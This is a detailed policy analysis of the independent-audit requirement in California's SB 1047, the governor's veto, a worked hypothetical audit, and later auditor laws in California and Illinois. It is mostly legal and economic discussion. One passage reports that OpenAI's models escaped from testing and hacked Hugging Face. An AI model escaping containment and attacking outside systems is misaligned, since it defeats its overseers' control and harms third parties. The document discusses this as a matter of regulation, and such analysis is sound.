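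Bengio came closer to arguing for audits later that month, when he told reporters that "we simply can't let them grade their own homework" (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). He may have meant regulation in general, but this is probably the best short argument anyone made for an independent audit during the debate.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of SB 1047's best-known academic opponents, argued in an August article for Fortune that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models, discourage open-source development and hurt academic research. These objections would have applied even without the audit requirement.

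Wiener may have had a tactical reason not to emphasize the audit. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" and argued that it codified promises the largest companies had already made. That described the testing duties well but fit the audit much less well, because the companies had not promised to pay an outside auditor every year to publish a list of their violations.

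#### Polls

Pollsters asked about safety tests, liability and regulation. In July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It found 59 percent in favor and 20 percent against. In a poll for the Center for AI Safety, 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test their models for safety risks.

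The California Chamber of Commerce got a very different result, with 28 percent in favor of the bill and 46 percent against, but its question was slanted against the bill. The Chamber described a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI, and warned that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats".

None of these questions mentioned an auditor, so the polls provide little evidence about whether Californians wanted audits. People who support testing may be happy for companies to do it themselves. After the veto, Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for the bill in public polling, but respondents had supported a short description of the bill that left out the audit.

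### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not use the word "audit" or refer to any outside checks. He summarized the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating the Board of Frontier Models. His mention of the board, which would have approved the rules for auditors, was his closest reference to audits.

He gave three main reasons for the veto. First, he objected to regulating models according to their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security".

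Newsom's second reason for the veto was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology and to rest on "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. His examples of the right approach were the federal guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and his administration's studies of risks to critical infrastructure.

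Newsom also rejected two arguments the industry often made. He accepted that California might need to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing, and he wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He wanted safety protocols, proactive guardrails and "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. A safety protocol is much easier to enforce if someone outside the company checks whether the company follows it, but Newsom did not discuss how the state would learn whether companies were complying.

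#### Would his reasons have applied to the audits?

Of Newsom's objections, the one about a false sense of security applies best to the audit requirement. Suppose an auditor found no violations at a large developer, and then a small company's specialized biology model helped someone make a pathogen. The small company would not have been audited, and the public might have felt safer than it was. But Newsom's complaint was about which models the bill covered, and the natural answer to that is to audit more companies.

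The objection about basic functions is weak when applied to audits. A developer would have needed an audit even if customers used its model only to write recipes, but it would have had to hire only one auditor a year, however many products used the model. Adding a recipe app would therefore have added almost nothing to its auditing costs.

The lack of evidence is a fairer criticism. Nobody had audited a frontier AI company in this way, so nobody could have shown that such audits reduced the risk of a catastrophe. But the audit reports would have provided some of the evidence that Newsom wanted, such as whether companies ran the tests they had promised. The audit clause was also fairly adaptable, because of its yearly rules and their link to guidance from the same federal institute that Newsom praised.

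### Responses to the veto

Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also argued that voluntary industry commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public.

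That would have been a natural place to mention the audits, but neither Wiener nor the three sponsors' representatives quoted in the release did. The background summary at the end covers testing, safeguards, whistleblowers and the public computing cluster, but not the audits.

Wiener also wrote that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. This suggests that Newsom's office had not asked him to remove or weaken the audit clause. The Legislature had already weakened the audit requirement once, so it would probably have been willing to weaken it again to save the bill.

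*California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024) quotes the governor's office as saying the bill "falls short of providing a flexible, comprehensive solution" to catastrophic risks. Newsom announced other measures on the day of the veto and asked a group of experts to develop an empirical, science-based analysis of the risks of frontier models. The online article *SB 1047 veto* names Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, as members. They led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group, which published its final report in 2025.

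#### What commentators inferred

Many people looked for reasons beyond the ones Newsom gave. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), on the legal site Lawfare, notes that the veto came amid strong resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, and summarizes the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) opens with a similar summary, covering safety plans, liability and the shutdown requirement.

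In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through Newsom's message line by line. He objected that the "safeguards and policies" mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This is a reasonable summary of the bill, and the auditor's main task would have been to check whether companies followed their policies. But Mowshowitz's reading does not show what Newsom thought of that task.

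### Did the audit clause contribute to the veto?

Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had minor objections to the audit clause, but there is no good evidence that it influenced Newsom's veto. His three main objections would all have remained if the Legislature had deleted the clause in August.

Newsom's silence about audits in his veto message does not by itself show that they played no part in his decision. He also left out open-source models and developers' liability, two of the loudest complaints about the bill, though he clearly cared about open source. At a technology conference on September 17, he had said that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community.

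But the audits also look unimportant if the real cause of the veto was pressure from the industry and its political allies, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Companies and trade associations wrote at length about why they wanted a veto, and most never mentioned audits. They may have disliked the idea of outside auditors more than they admitted in their letters, and the cost of audits may have added slightly to the impression that the bill was burdensome.

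## How the first audits would have run in 2026

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would have had to hire their first auditors in 2026. This section illustrates the process with a hypothetical company, Acme, and the actual duties and penalties in the enrolled text. Acme trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost $150 million at average cloud prices, so the model exceeds both the computing and cost thresholds for a covered model. Acme starts training in February 2026, finishes in June, tests the model in July and releases it on September 1.

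### Hiring the auditor

Acme could have hired its auditor on any day of 2026. An auditor who started in May could have watched the July tests, while one who started in December would have had only the records. The bill did not reward hiring early, so a developer that wanted an easy audit would probably have waited. Suppose Acme behaves well and hires an accounting firm in May, and the firm brings in specialists in hacking and biology.

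The state would not yet have issued its audit rules, so the contract would have had to settle most practical questions, such as whether the auditor could interview staff, rerun tests and take away copies of documents. Acme could not have required complete silence from the auditor, because the bill would have voided any contract term that would "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of liability under it. Such terms probably include a promise not to answer the Attorney General's questions.

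Eight auditors working for four months would have spent about 5,100 hours on the audit. At an assumed $400 an hour, Acme would have paid about $2 million, or 1.4 percent of the cost of the computing used for training.

### Documents and interviews

The auditor would probably have gone through Section 22603 duty by duty, asking for evidence on each.

| Duty | Evidence the auditor requests | What the auditor finds at Acme |
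|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Access logs for the servers that store the model's weights | An intruder got in on August 3 but copied nothing |
| Reporting incidents within 72 hours | Security staff's records and Acme's reports to the Attorney General | Acme reported the intrusion on August 10 |
| Full shutdown | Records of a practice shutdown | The drill left out copies of the model on a partner's servers |
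| Testing before release | Raw test logs, with the version of the model in each test | Most of the hacking tests used an earlier version |
| Statement of compliance | The signed statement and the files the officer reviewed | Acme sent it on September 28, within the 30 days allowed |

Some of these findings are open to dispute. Acme learned of the intrusion on August 3, so its report was due by August 6. But the bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and Acme could argue that an intruder who copied nothing had not increased any risk. The auditor would have had to decide whether to call the late report a violation or only describe it.

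The shutdown finding would have depended on whether Acme or the partner controlled the partner's copies. Acme would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, so the auditor would have wanted to know whether any hospitals or power companies relied on the model.

Interviews would have helped the auditor most with the test logs. An engineer might have explained that Acme resumed training on July 20 to improve the model's coding and did not repeat the earlier tests. But the auditor could have interviewed engineers only if the contract allowed it.

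Federal contracts could have left another gap. Section 22603 did not apply to a product to the extent that the section's requirements would "strictly conflict" with a federal contract. If Acme had sold a version of the model to the Defense Department under a contract that barred outsiders from its tests, the auditor might have had to leave that version out, though the public version would still have needed an audit.

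### Checking the protocol against the test records

In its protocol, Acme promised to give the model 50 hacking tasks and let it attempt each one ten times before release. The logs contain all 500 attempts, but 380 took place before July 20, and only the other 120 used the version Acme released. Acme had a duty to implement its protocol as written, so this is a violation unless the protocol allowed tests on earlier versions.

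The auditor could then have rerun a sample of perhaps 100 attempts. If the earlier version succeeded in 6 percent of its attempts and the released one in 12 percent, Acme's shortcut would have hidden a real increase in ability. If the rates were about the same, Acme would still have broken its protocol, but the auditor could have told readers that the tests were probably not misleading. Without a rerun, the auditor could only have reported that it was unknown whether the tests were misleading.

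Fine-tuning would have been harder to check. Acme remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 15 percent of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning on that scale would have cost Acme $22.5 million, which it would hardly have spent on a test, so its protocol would have had to estimate the danger from much smaller experiments. An auditor could have confirmed that Acme ran those experiments, but not that the results would hold for a fine-tuning run a thousand times larger.

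### Internal controls

Acme has met its duty to designate a senior person responsible for compliance by naming a vice president. The auditor finds from the dates on internal emails that the vice president received the hacking results on September 3, two days after the release, and so had no chance to object beforehand.

Employee complaints might have shown the same problem sooner. The bill's whistleblower section required developers to let staff report violations anonymously, keep the complaints for seven years and share them with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer had complained in August about the missing tests, the auditor would have wanted to see the complaint as evidence that Acme's managers had been warned. But the complaints process was outside Section 22603, so Acme might have refused to hand over its files. The auditor could have replied that the complaint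 was necessary for assessing internal controls. That is the better argument, but no state rule would have settled the dispute in 2026.

### The report and its redactions

The lead auditor signs the report on December 11. It lists the hacking tests and the late incident report as violations and describes the incomplete shutdown drill. It also makes a nonbinding recommendation that Acme repeat its tests whenever it resumes training.

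Before publishing, Acme removes three things:

- the details of the hacking tasks, which could help a criminal and which Acme can fairly remove for public safety;
- the way the intruder got in, which it can also remove if other attackers could still use it;
- the dates of the intrusion and of Acme's report to the Attorney General, which it calls trade secrets.

The dates are not trade secrets in any ordinary sense, since a competitor gains nothing from knowing that Acme missed a deadline, but Acme did not need prior approval to redact them. Acme publishes the report on its website on January 15, 2027 and sends the same copy to the Attorney General. Four and a half months after the model's release, the public learns that Acme tested the wrong version.

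### The Attorney General's request

The Attorney General could have asked for the full report without giving a reason, and Acme would have had to provide access. The missing dates would then have been obvious. The Attorney General could also have compared the report with the statement of compliance from September. If the statement described 500 hacking tests on the released model, Acme would have needed to justify that claim.

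The Attorney General would have had a right to see the full audit report and the full protocol, but not the auditor's notes or Acme's raw test logs. Getting those would probably have required a subpoena or a lawsuit.

Acme might well have settled at this point by restoring the dates and repeating the tests. If it refused, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to do both. The Attorney General could not have obtained a large fine, because the violations had not hurt anyone, damaged property, led to theft, or created an imminent threat.

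### The largest fines

If Acme had spent $150 million on computing, it would have risked a fine of up to $15 million (10 percent of that amount) for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $45 million (30 percent) for a later one.

Suppose the August intruder had copied the model's weights and Acme's security had been unreasonably poor. Acme could have faced a fine of up to $15 million, even if the thief never used the model. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the violation caused the theft. Poor security clearly could have caused it, but a late report about the theft could not have, so the late report could have led to such a fine only if the delay caused further harm.

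The bill did not specify whether two violations in one lawsuit counted as a first violation and a later one. If they did, Acme could have faced up to $60 million in penalties, though a judge could have imposed much less.

The fines are also small compared with the harms the bill aimed to prevent. If a cyberattack caused $500 million of damage, a $15 million fine would equal 3 percent of that damage and a $45 million fine 9 percent. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, which could have been far larger than the fine.

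### If Acme had skipped the audit

Suppose instead that Acme hires nobody in 2026 and nothing bad happens. The smaller fines of $50,000 and $100,000 would not have applied either, because they were for auditors and operators of computing clusters. Section 22606 left the Attorney General with these remedies:

- **An injunction or declaration.** A court could have ordered Acme to hire an auditor, or declared that it had broken the law. Defying an injunction can be contempt of court, so this was the most useful remedy.
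- **Damages.** The Attorney General would have had to show a loss, and it is hard to see who loses money directly because an audit did not happen.
- **Punitive damages.** These require oppression, fraud or malice under California law, so a simple failure to hire an auditor would probably not have been enough.
- **Attorney's fees and costs.** Acme might have had to pay the state's legal bill.
- **Any other relief the court considered appropriate.** A judge might have appointed an outside monitor at Acme's expense, but would probably not have invented a fine that the Legislature had left out.

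Acme would have saved about $2 million by skipping the audit and would mainly have risked a court order to do it late, which is a poor deterrent. A well-known company would also have had to explain the missing report to customers and journalists, and if its model later caused harm, a court might have treated the skipped audit as evidence of carelessness. Those risks would probably have persuaded most large developers to comply, but they would have mattered less to a company already on bad terms with regulators.

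### The rules and the federal institute

Acme's auditor would have finished before the state's rules were due on January 1, 2027. California agencies normally have to publish proposed regulations for at least 45 days of public comment, so a draft might have been available by autumn 2026. A careful auditor would have read the draft, although there would have been no penalty for ignoring it.

The minimum for California's audit rules would have depended partly on guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Lutnick presented the change as a turn away from regulation. He said the center would be the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

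The center kept examining models. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites its finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar American ones. That work helps a developer plan its tests, but it does not tell an auditor how to examine a company.

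The new name would probably not have caused a legal problem, because a court could have treated the center as the institute's successor, and the center was still part of NIST, which the bill named separately. The change of purpose mattered more. If the center had published nothing about audits, there would have been almost no federal minimum, and California could have written almost any rules. If it had published guidance that favored light, voluntary checks, developers could have argued that stricter state rules were inconsistent with it. California's best reply would have been that the words "at a minimum" allowed it to go further.

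### Which developers the bill would have covered

AI companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had used at least 10^25 operations. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI called the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thought the true one was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

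Estimates for other models could easily have fallen on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and rated that figure as low precision. When it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the true figure for GPT-4.5 could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

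Later estimates differ even more. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in 2026 was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which would imply a run of 2.5 × 10^27 by mid-2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

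Anthropic's own disclosure casts some doubt on Epoch AI's view that a large number of models would qualify under compute thresholds unless regulators raised them over time. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This is better evidence than any outside estimate, at least for Anthropic.

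#### The cost test

A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. That is 98 cents per 10^18 operations, just under the $1 at which the bill's cost and computing thresholds coincide. Epoch AI also found that AI chip performance per dollar was improving by 49 percent a year. If cloud prices fell at the same rate, the price would have been about 66 cents a year later, and $100 million would have bought 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

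This calculation is rough because cloud prices do not follow chip prices exactly. But it suggests that by mid-2026 the cost test would have been the stricter one, and that a model trained with, say, 1.2 × 10^26 operations would not have needed an audit.

#### The likely list

| Developer | Best public evidence | Covered in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Two 2025 models at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates | Almost certainly |
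| OpenAI | Singer and Phillips-Robins report outside estimates above 10^26 in October 2025 | Very probably |
| Anthropic | Kaplan's "most" suggests that some 2026 models used more than 10^26 | Probably, for its largest models |
| Google | No reliable public figure, but enormous computing resources | Probably |
| Meta | Epoch AI put Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 in mid-2025, while it was still in training | Unclear |
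| DeepSeek | Singer and Phillips-Robins put its models below 10^26 in October 2025 | Probably not |

About four companies would therefore have needed an auditor. Whether Anthropic would have needed one depends on a few of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 5.5 probably did too, but thought that several earlier Opus models used less. Nesov used a working figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0. At 66 cents per 10^18 operations, that would cost about $200 million, so the model would pass both tests.

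The bill would not have covered every model from a covered company. Anthropic's auditor would have examined how the company handled Mythos and Fable, but could have ignored most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those might have been trained on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation. The bill counted modified copies of a covered model as derivatives, but a smaller model with its own weights is not a copy, so the bill probably would not have covered it either.

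The fines would also have favored efficient developers. At 10 and 30 percent of the estimated training cost, fines for Grok 4 could have reached $49 million and $147 million. A company that trained an equally dangerous model for $110 million would have risked fines of $11 million and $33 million, and one that trained such a model for $90 million would have had no duties under the bill.

#### Whether the state could have lowered the threshold

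Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in December 2026 that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and said Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He gave the Hugging Face incident as an example of what the higher threshold had missed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 1047, OpenAI would have had to report such an escape within 72 hours only if it involved a covered model or a derivative and had increased the risk of a critical harm.

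From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, but this would have made almost no difference. A covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that amount. At 66 cents per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs $6.6 million, and the smallest covered model would still have needed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

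Sacks objected that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. The $100 million test would have prevented that, but although Anthropic is one of the richest laboratories, the test would also have exempted most of its 2026 models.

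## 2025 to December 2026: later audit laws and the growth of auditing

As of December 2026, no state law yet requires frontier AI developers to undergo a yearly audit, but Illinois has passed one that will from January 2028. California has passed two laws about who may audit AI systems, but does not require companies to hire an auditor. Some developers have voluntarily allowed outside examinations.

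### The expert group's case for outside assessment

The expert group that Newsom set up after the veto published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next AI bill, quotes the report at length. The experts argued that transparency was not enough, because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand their own technology's risks. They called third-party risk assessment "essential" and said it could involve thousands of testers who were independent of the company and came from a much wider range of backgrounds.

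The experts also thought companies would benefit. A developer that could show outside verification might face less liability after an accident, and companies would have a stronger incentive to adopt good safety practices if everyone could see which companies had not.

Most of this supports model evaluation more than it supports the audit in SB 1047. Thousands of volunteers can try to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, but they cannot read a developer's internal emails. The experts also wanted assessors with no "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, and contrasted them with hired contractors. An auditor hired by the developer, as under SB 1047, would not have met that standard.

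People who commented on the group's March draft said that outside evaluation was immature and had too few standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. This objection had been rare in letters about SB 1047.

### The audit clause in SB 53

Wiener's SB 53 had no audit requirement at first. The July 8, 2025 version would have required the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, but had no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous models. Wiener agreed to add an audit requirement to the bill for the committee's July 16 hearing.

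From January 1, 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and identified any passages too unclear to determine compliance. This would have been much easier than the audit in SB 1047, because the auditor would not have had to decide whether the tests the developer promised were good enough.

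The amendment would have required every auditor to employ or contract at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the safety of AI models. SB 1047 allowed such a joint team but did not require it.

The public would have learned far less, because the Attorney General would have published only anonymized, aggregated information from the high-level summaries that auditors would have sent within 30 days. With perhaps five companies to aggregate, it is hard to see how that information could have been both anonymous and useful. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the amendment gave the Attorney General no express right to see it.

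SB 53 added financial penalties for developers, which would probably have faced only a court order for skipping an audit under SB 1047. A developer that knowingly broke the SB 53 requirement without creating a serious danger could have been liable for up to $100,000. That is 5 percent of the $2 million that Acme's audit cost in the earlier example, so it would have been a weak deterrent. Auditors could have been liable for up to $10,000 per violation, a fifth of the likely limit for a first violation under SB 1047.

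#### Why the committee wanted a delay

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection likened self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that the auditing industry was underdeveloped, but argued that governments should help create useful markets when economic forces do not. Starting the audit requirement in 2030 would give auditors a "four-year runway", compared with 15 months under SB 1047.

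A distant deadline creates an industry only if firms believe it will hold. An accounting firm that hired AI specialists in August 2025 to prepare for a 2030 deadline would have learned within months that the Legislature had not kept it.

#### The opposition and the enacted law

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a trade group, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 21 that the audits were premature even with the delay, and doubted that the field would be mature by 2030. It argued that companies had few ways to identify a reputable auditor and that auditors had no uniform standards to apply. BSA also worried that auditors would see trade secrets and customers' personal data, and that their access to the AI system could create security problems.

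BSA was right that a delay does not guarantee standards. Its claim that the bill "offers no protection" for confidential information in the auditor's summary was weaker, because the July amendments exempted the summaries from public records requests and barred the Attorney General from publishing trade secrets. The amendments did not require the auditor to leave secrets out of the summary, which may be what BSA meant.

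The Legislature dropped the audit clause before SB 53 became law later that year. The enacted law, which took effect in January 2026, instead requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a policy commitment in the company's own words rather than an audit mandate. Developers must comply with their frameworks and risk fines of up to $1 million if they don't. A company that promises a yearly audit therefore has to carry it out, but the law lets a company promise much less.

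The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists three bills besides SB 53 whose earlier versions required outside audits: SB 503 on biased health care software, and AB 1064 and SB 243 on companion chatbots. As of July 2026, California had not enacted an independent audit requirement in any AI bill.

The committee based its explanation on a letter opposing AB 1405, a 2025 bill on AI auditors. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognized credentials, follow clear standards and face consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules for auditors, rather than a lack of interest in audits. That conclusion explains what California did next, but it is generous, since the Chamber and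 TechNet then objected to a bill that would have supplied such rules.

### California's two laws on auditors

AB 1405 and SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, wrote AB 1405, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813. Both laws assign duties to the Government Operations Agency, which would have written the audit rules under SB 1047.

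#### AB 1405: a register of auditors

AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. Auditors will pay yearly fees and show their registration numbers in their advertising, and the public will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

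The registration requirement addresses a gap in SB 1047, which gave auditors no license that they could lose for dishonesty. It is closer to the optional accreditation in the bill's earliest versions than to the final text, but auditors must register. Registration is also easier to obtain than accreditation because it mainly involves supplying information and paying a fee.

The independence rules became weaker as the bill moved through the Legislature. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. It also bans audits by anyone with an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, which could cover a recent employee but is easier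 to dispute than a fixed 12-month ban. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements if they meet certain conditions, presumably because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them.

#### SB 813: designated verification organizations

SB 813 creates a higher status for some auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an "independent verification organization" as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must work out how auditors apply for this status, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose it, but the law sets no deadline for designating the first one.

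The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a similar gap, but a delay under SB 813 would do little harm, because that bill expressly does not require any company to use a verification organization or undergo an audit.

The agency must consider whether applicants employ people with enough technical expertise and manage their conflicts of interest. A verification organization may charge the company it examines reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result, a restriction that SB 1047 did not include.

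Each organization will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding and governance. Californians may learn a fair amount about the auditors from these reports, but SB 813 does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

The law is also much weaker than its early drafts. One version would have given a developer a complete defense in injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. A later one would have required courts to presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted text makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case, which is roughly how a court would probably have treated an audit under SB 1047.

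As late as July 2026, SB 813 also included a seven-member state commission to write standards for audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for every industry that uses AI. Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and the standards. The agency will therefore assess whether auditors are qualified, but it won't set standards for their audits. SB 1047 would have required the agency to write binding rules for audits, but it had almost no requirements for who could conduct them.

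SB 813 then passed the Assembly 67 to 6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a legislative tracking page.

### The industry divides

The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws. In its letter on AB 1405, it objected that AI auditing had no robust framework for governing auditors' professional conduct (Business Software Alliance, 2025). A year later, SB 813 offered the beginnings of such a framework, but the group called it premature because the Legislature had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an audit (Business Software Alliance, 2026). Together, these objections would make progress difficult, because audit requirements and rules for auditors would each have to wait for the other.

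BSA's alternative was to rely on international standards and accreditation. It pointed out that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for a verification organization and does not require independent validation of the organization's methods, so a state designation might give a weak auditor undeserved credibility. The worry is reasonable, although the agency can still include such requirements in its criteria.

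BSA's best argument was that voluntary audits could become compulsory in practice, because if an audit counts as relevant evidence after an accident, a company without one may look careless in court. BSA asked the Legislature to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The enacted law protects companies from liability based solely on failing to follow a standard, but it does not go as far as BSA wanted. People who wanted mandatory audits may see the pressure to get an audit as the most useful part of the law.

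For high-risk uses, BSA would rather have companies run risk management programs and write their own impact assessments. SB 1047 already included some first-party checks of this kind. They may help a careful company find its mistakes, but they don't let outsiders tell which companies are careful.

OpenAI belonged to BSA when BSA sent these letters, but it publicly supported the Illinois bill that required yearly audits. Anthropic also supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. BSA's 2026 membership list also includes EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, which could plausibly sell AI audits.

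Anthropic's position had changed a great deal since August 2024, when it complained to Newsom about the state's power over auditing. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing and auditing, as airplanes do, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail. Amodei wanted qualified third parties to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. This goes well beyond the final text of SB 1047, under which no audit could have blocked a release. The closest precedent is the certificate that the bill briefly contained in June 2024, though it depended on a company's compliance rather than mainly on the model, as Amodei's proposal does.

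Anthropic published a policy framework with the essay. Under it, outside evaluators would have access to the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, publish their own review, and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Of these measures, SB 1047 included only access to unredacted material.

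### Illinois, New York and Congress

Illinois is the only state that has passed a requirement for yearly audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and its combined revenue with its affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year.

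These tests would cover slightly different companies from SB 1047's. Illinois sets no minimum training cost, so a high-revenue company would still need an audit even if computing became cheaper. But a startup with $2 billion from investors and little revenue, which SB 1047 would have covered, would not need an audit in Illinois, however large its model.

#### What Illinois took from SB 1047 and what it changed

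Parts of the audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are so close to SB 1047 that the drafters probably worked from it, directly or through a later bill. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years.

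The Illinois law fixes several of the weaknesses in SB 1047:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.
- The report must give a view on whether the developer has substantially complied, and must describe the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.
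- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can.

The last of these would have required Acme, the hypothetical developer that redacted the dates of an intrusion by calling them trade secrets, to explain the redaction publicly.

The Illinois audit is narrower in other ways. It covers only the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, which contains no general duty of reasonable care. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so an auditor would not have to check whether a company like Acme had reported its intrusion on time. The auditor mostly has to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, as in the abandoned clause of SB 53.

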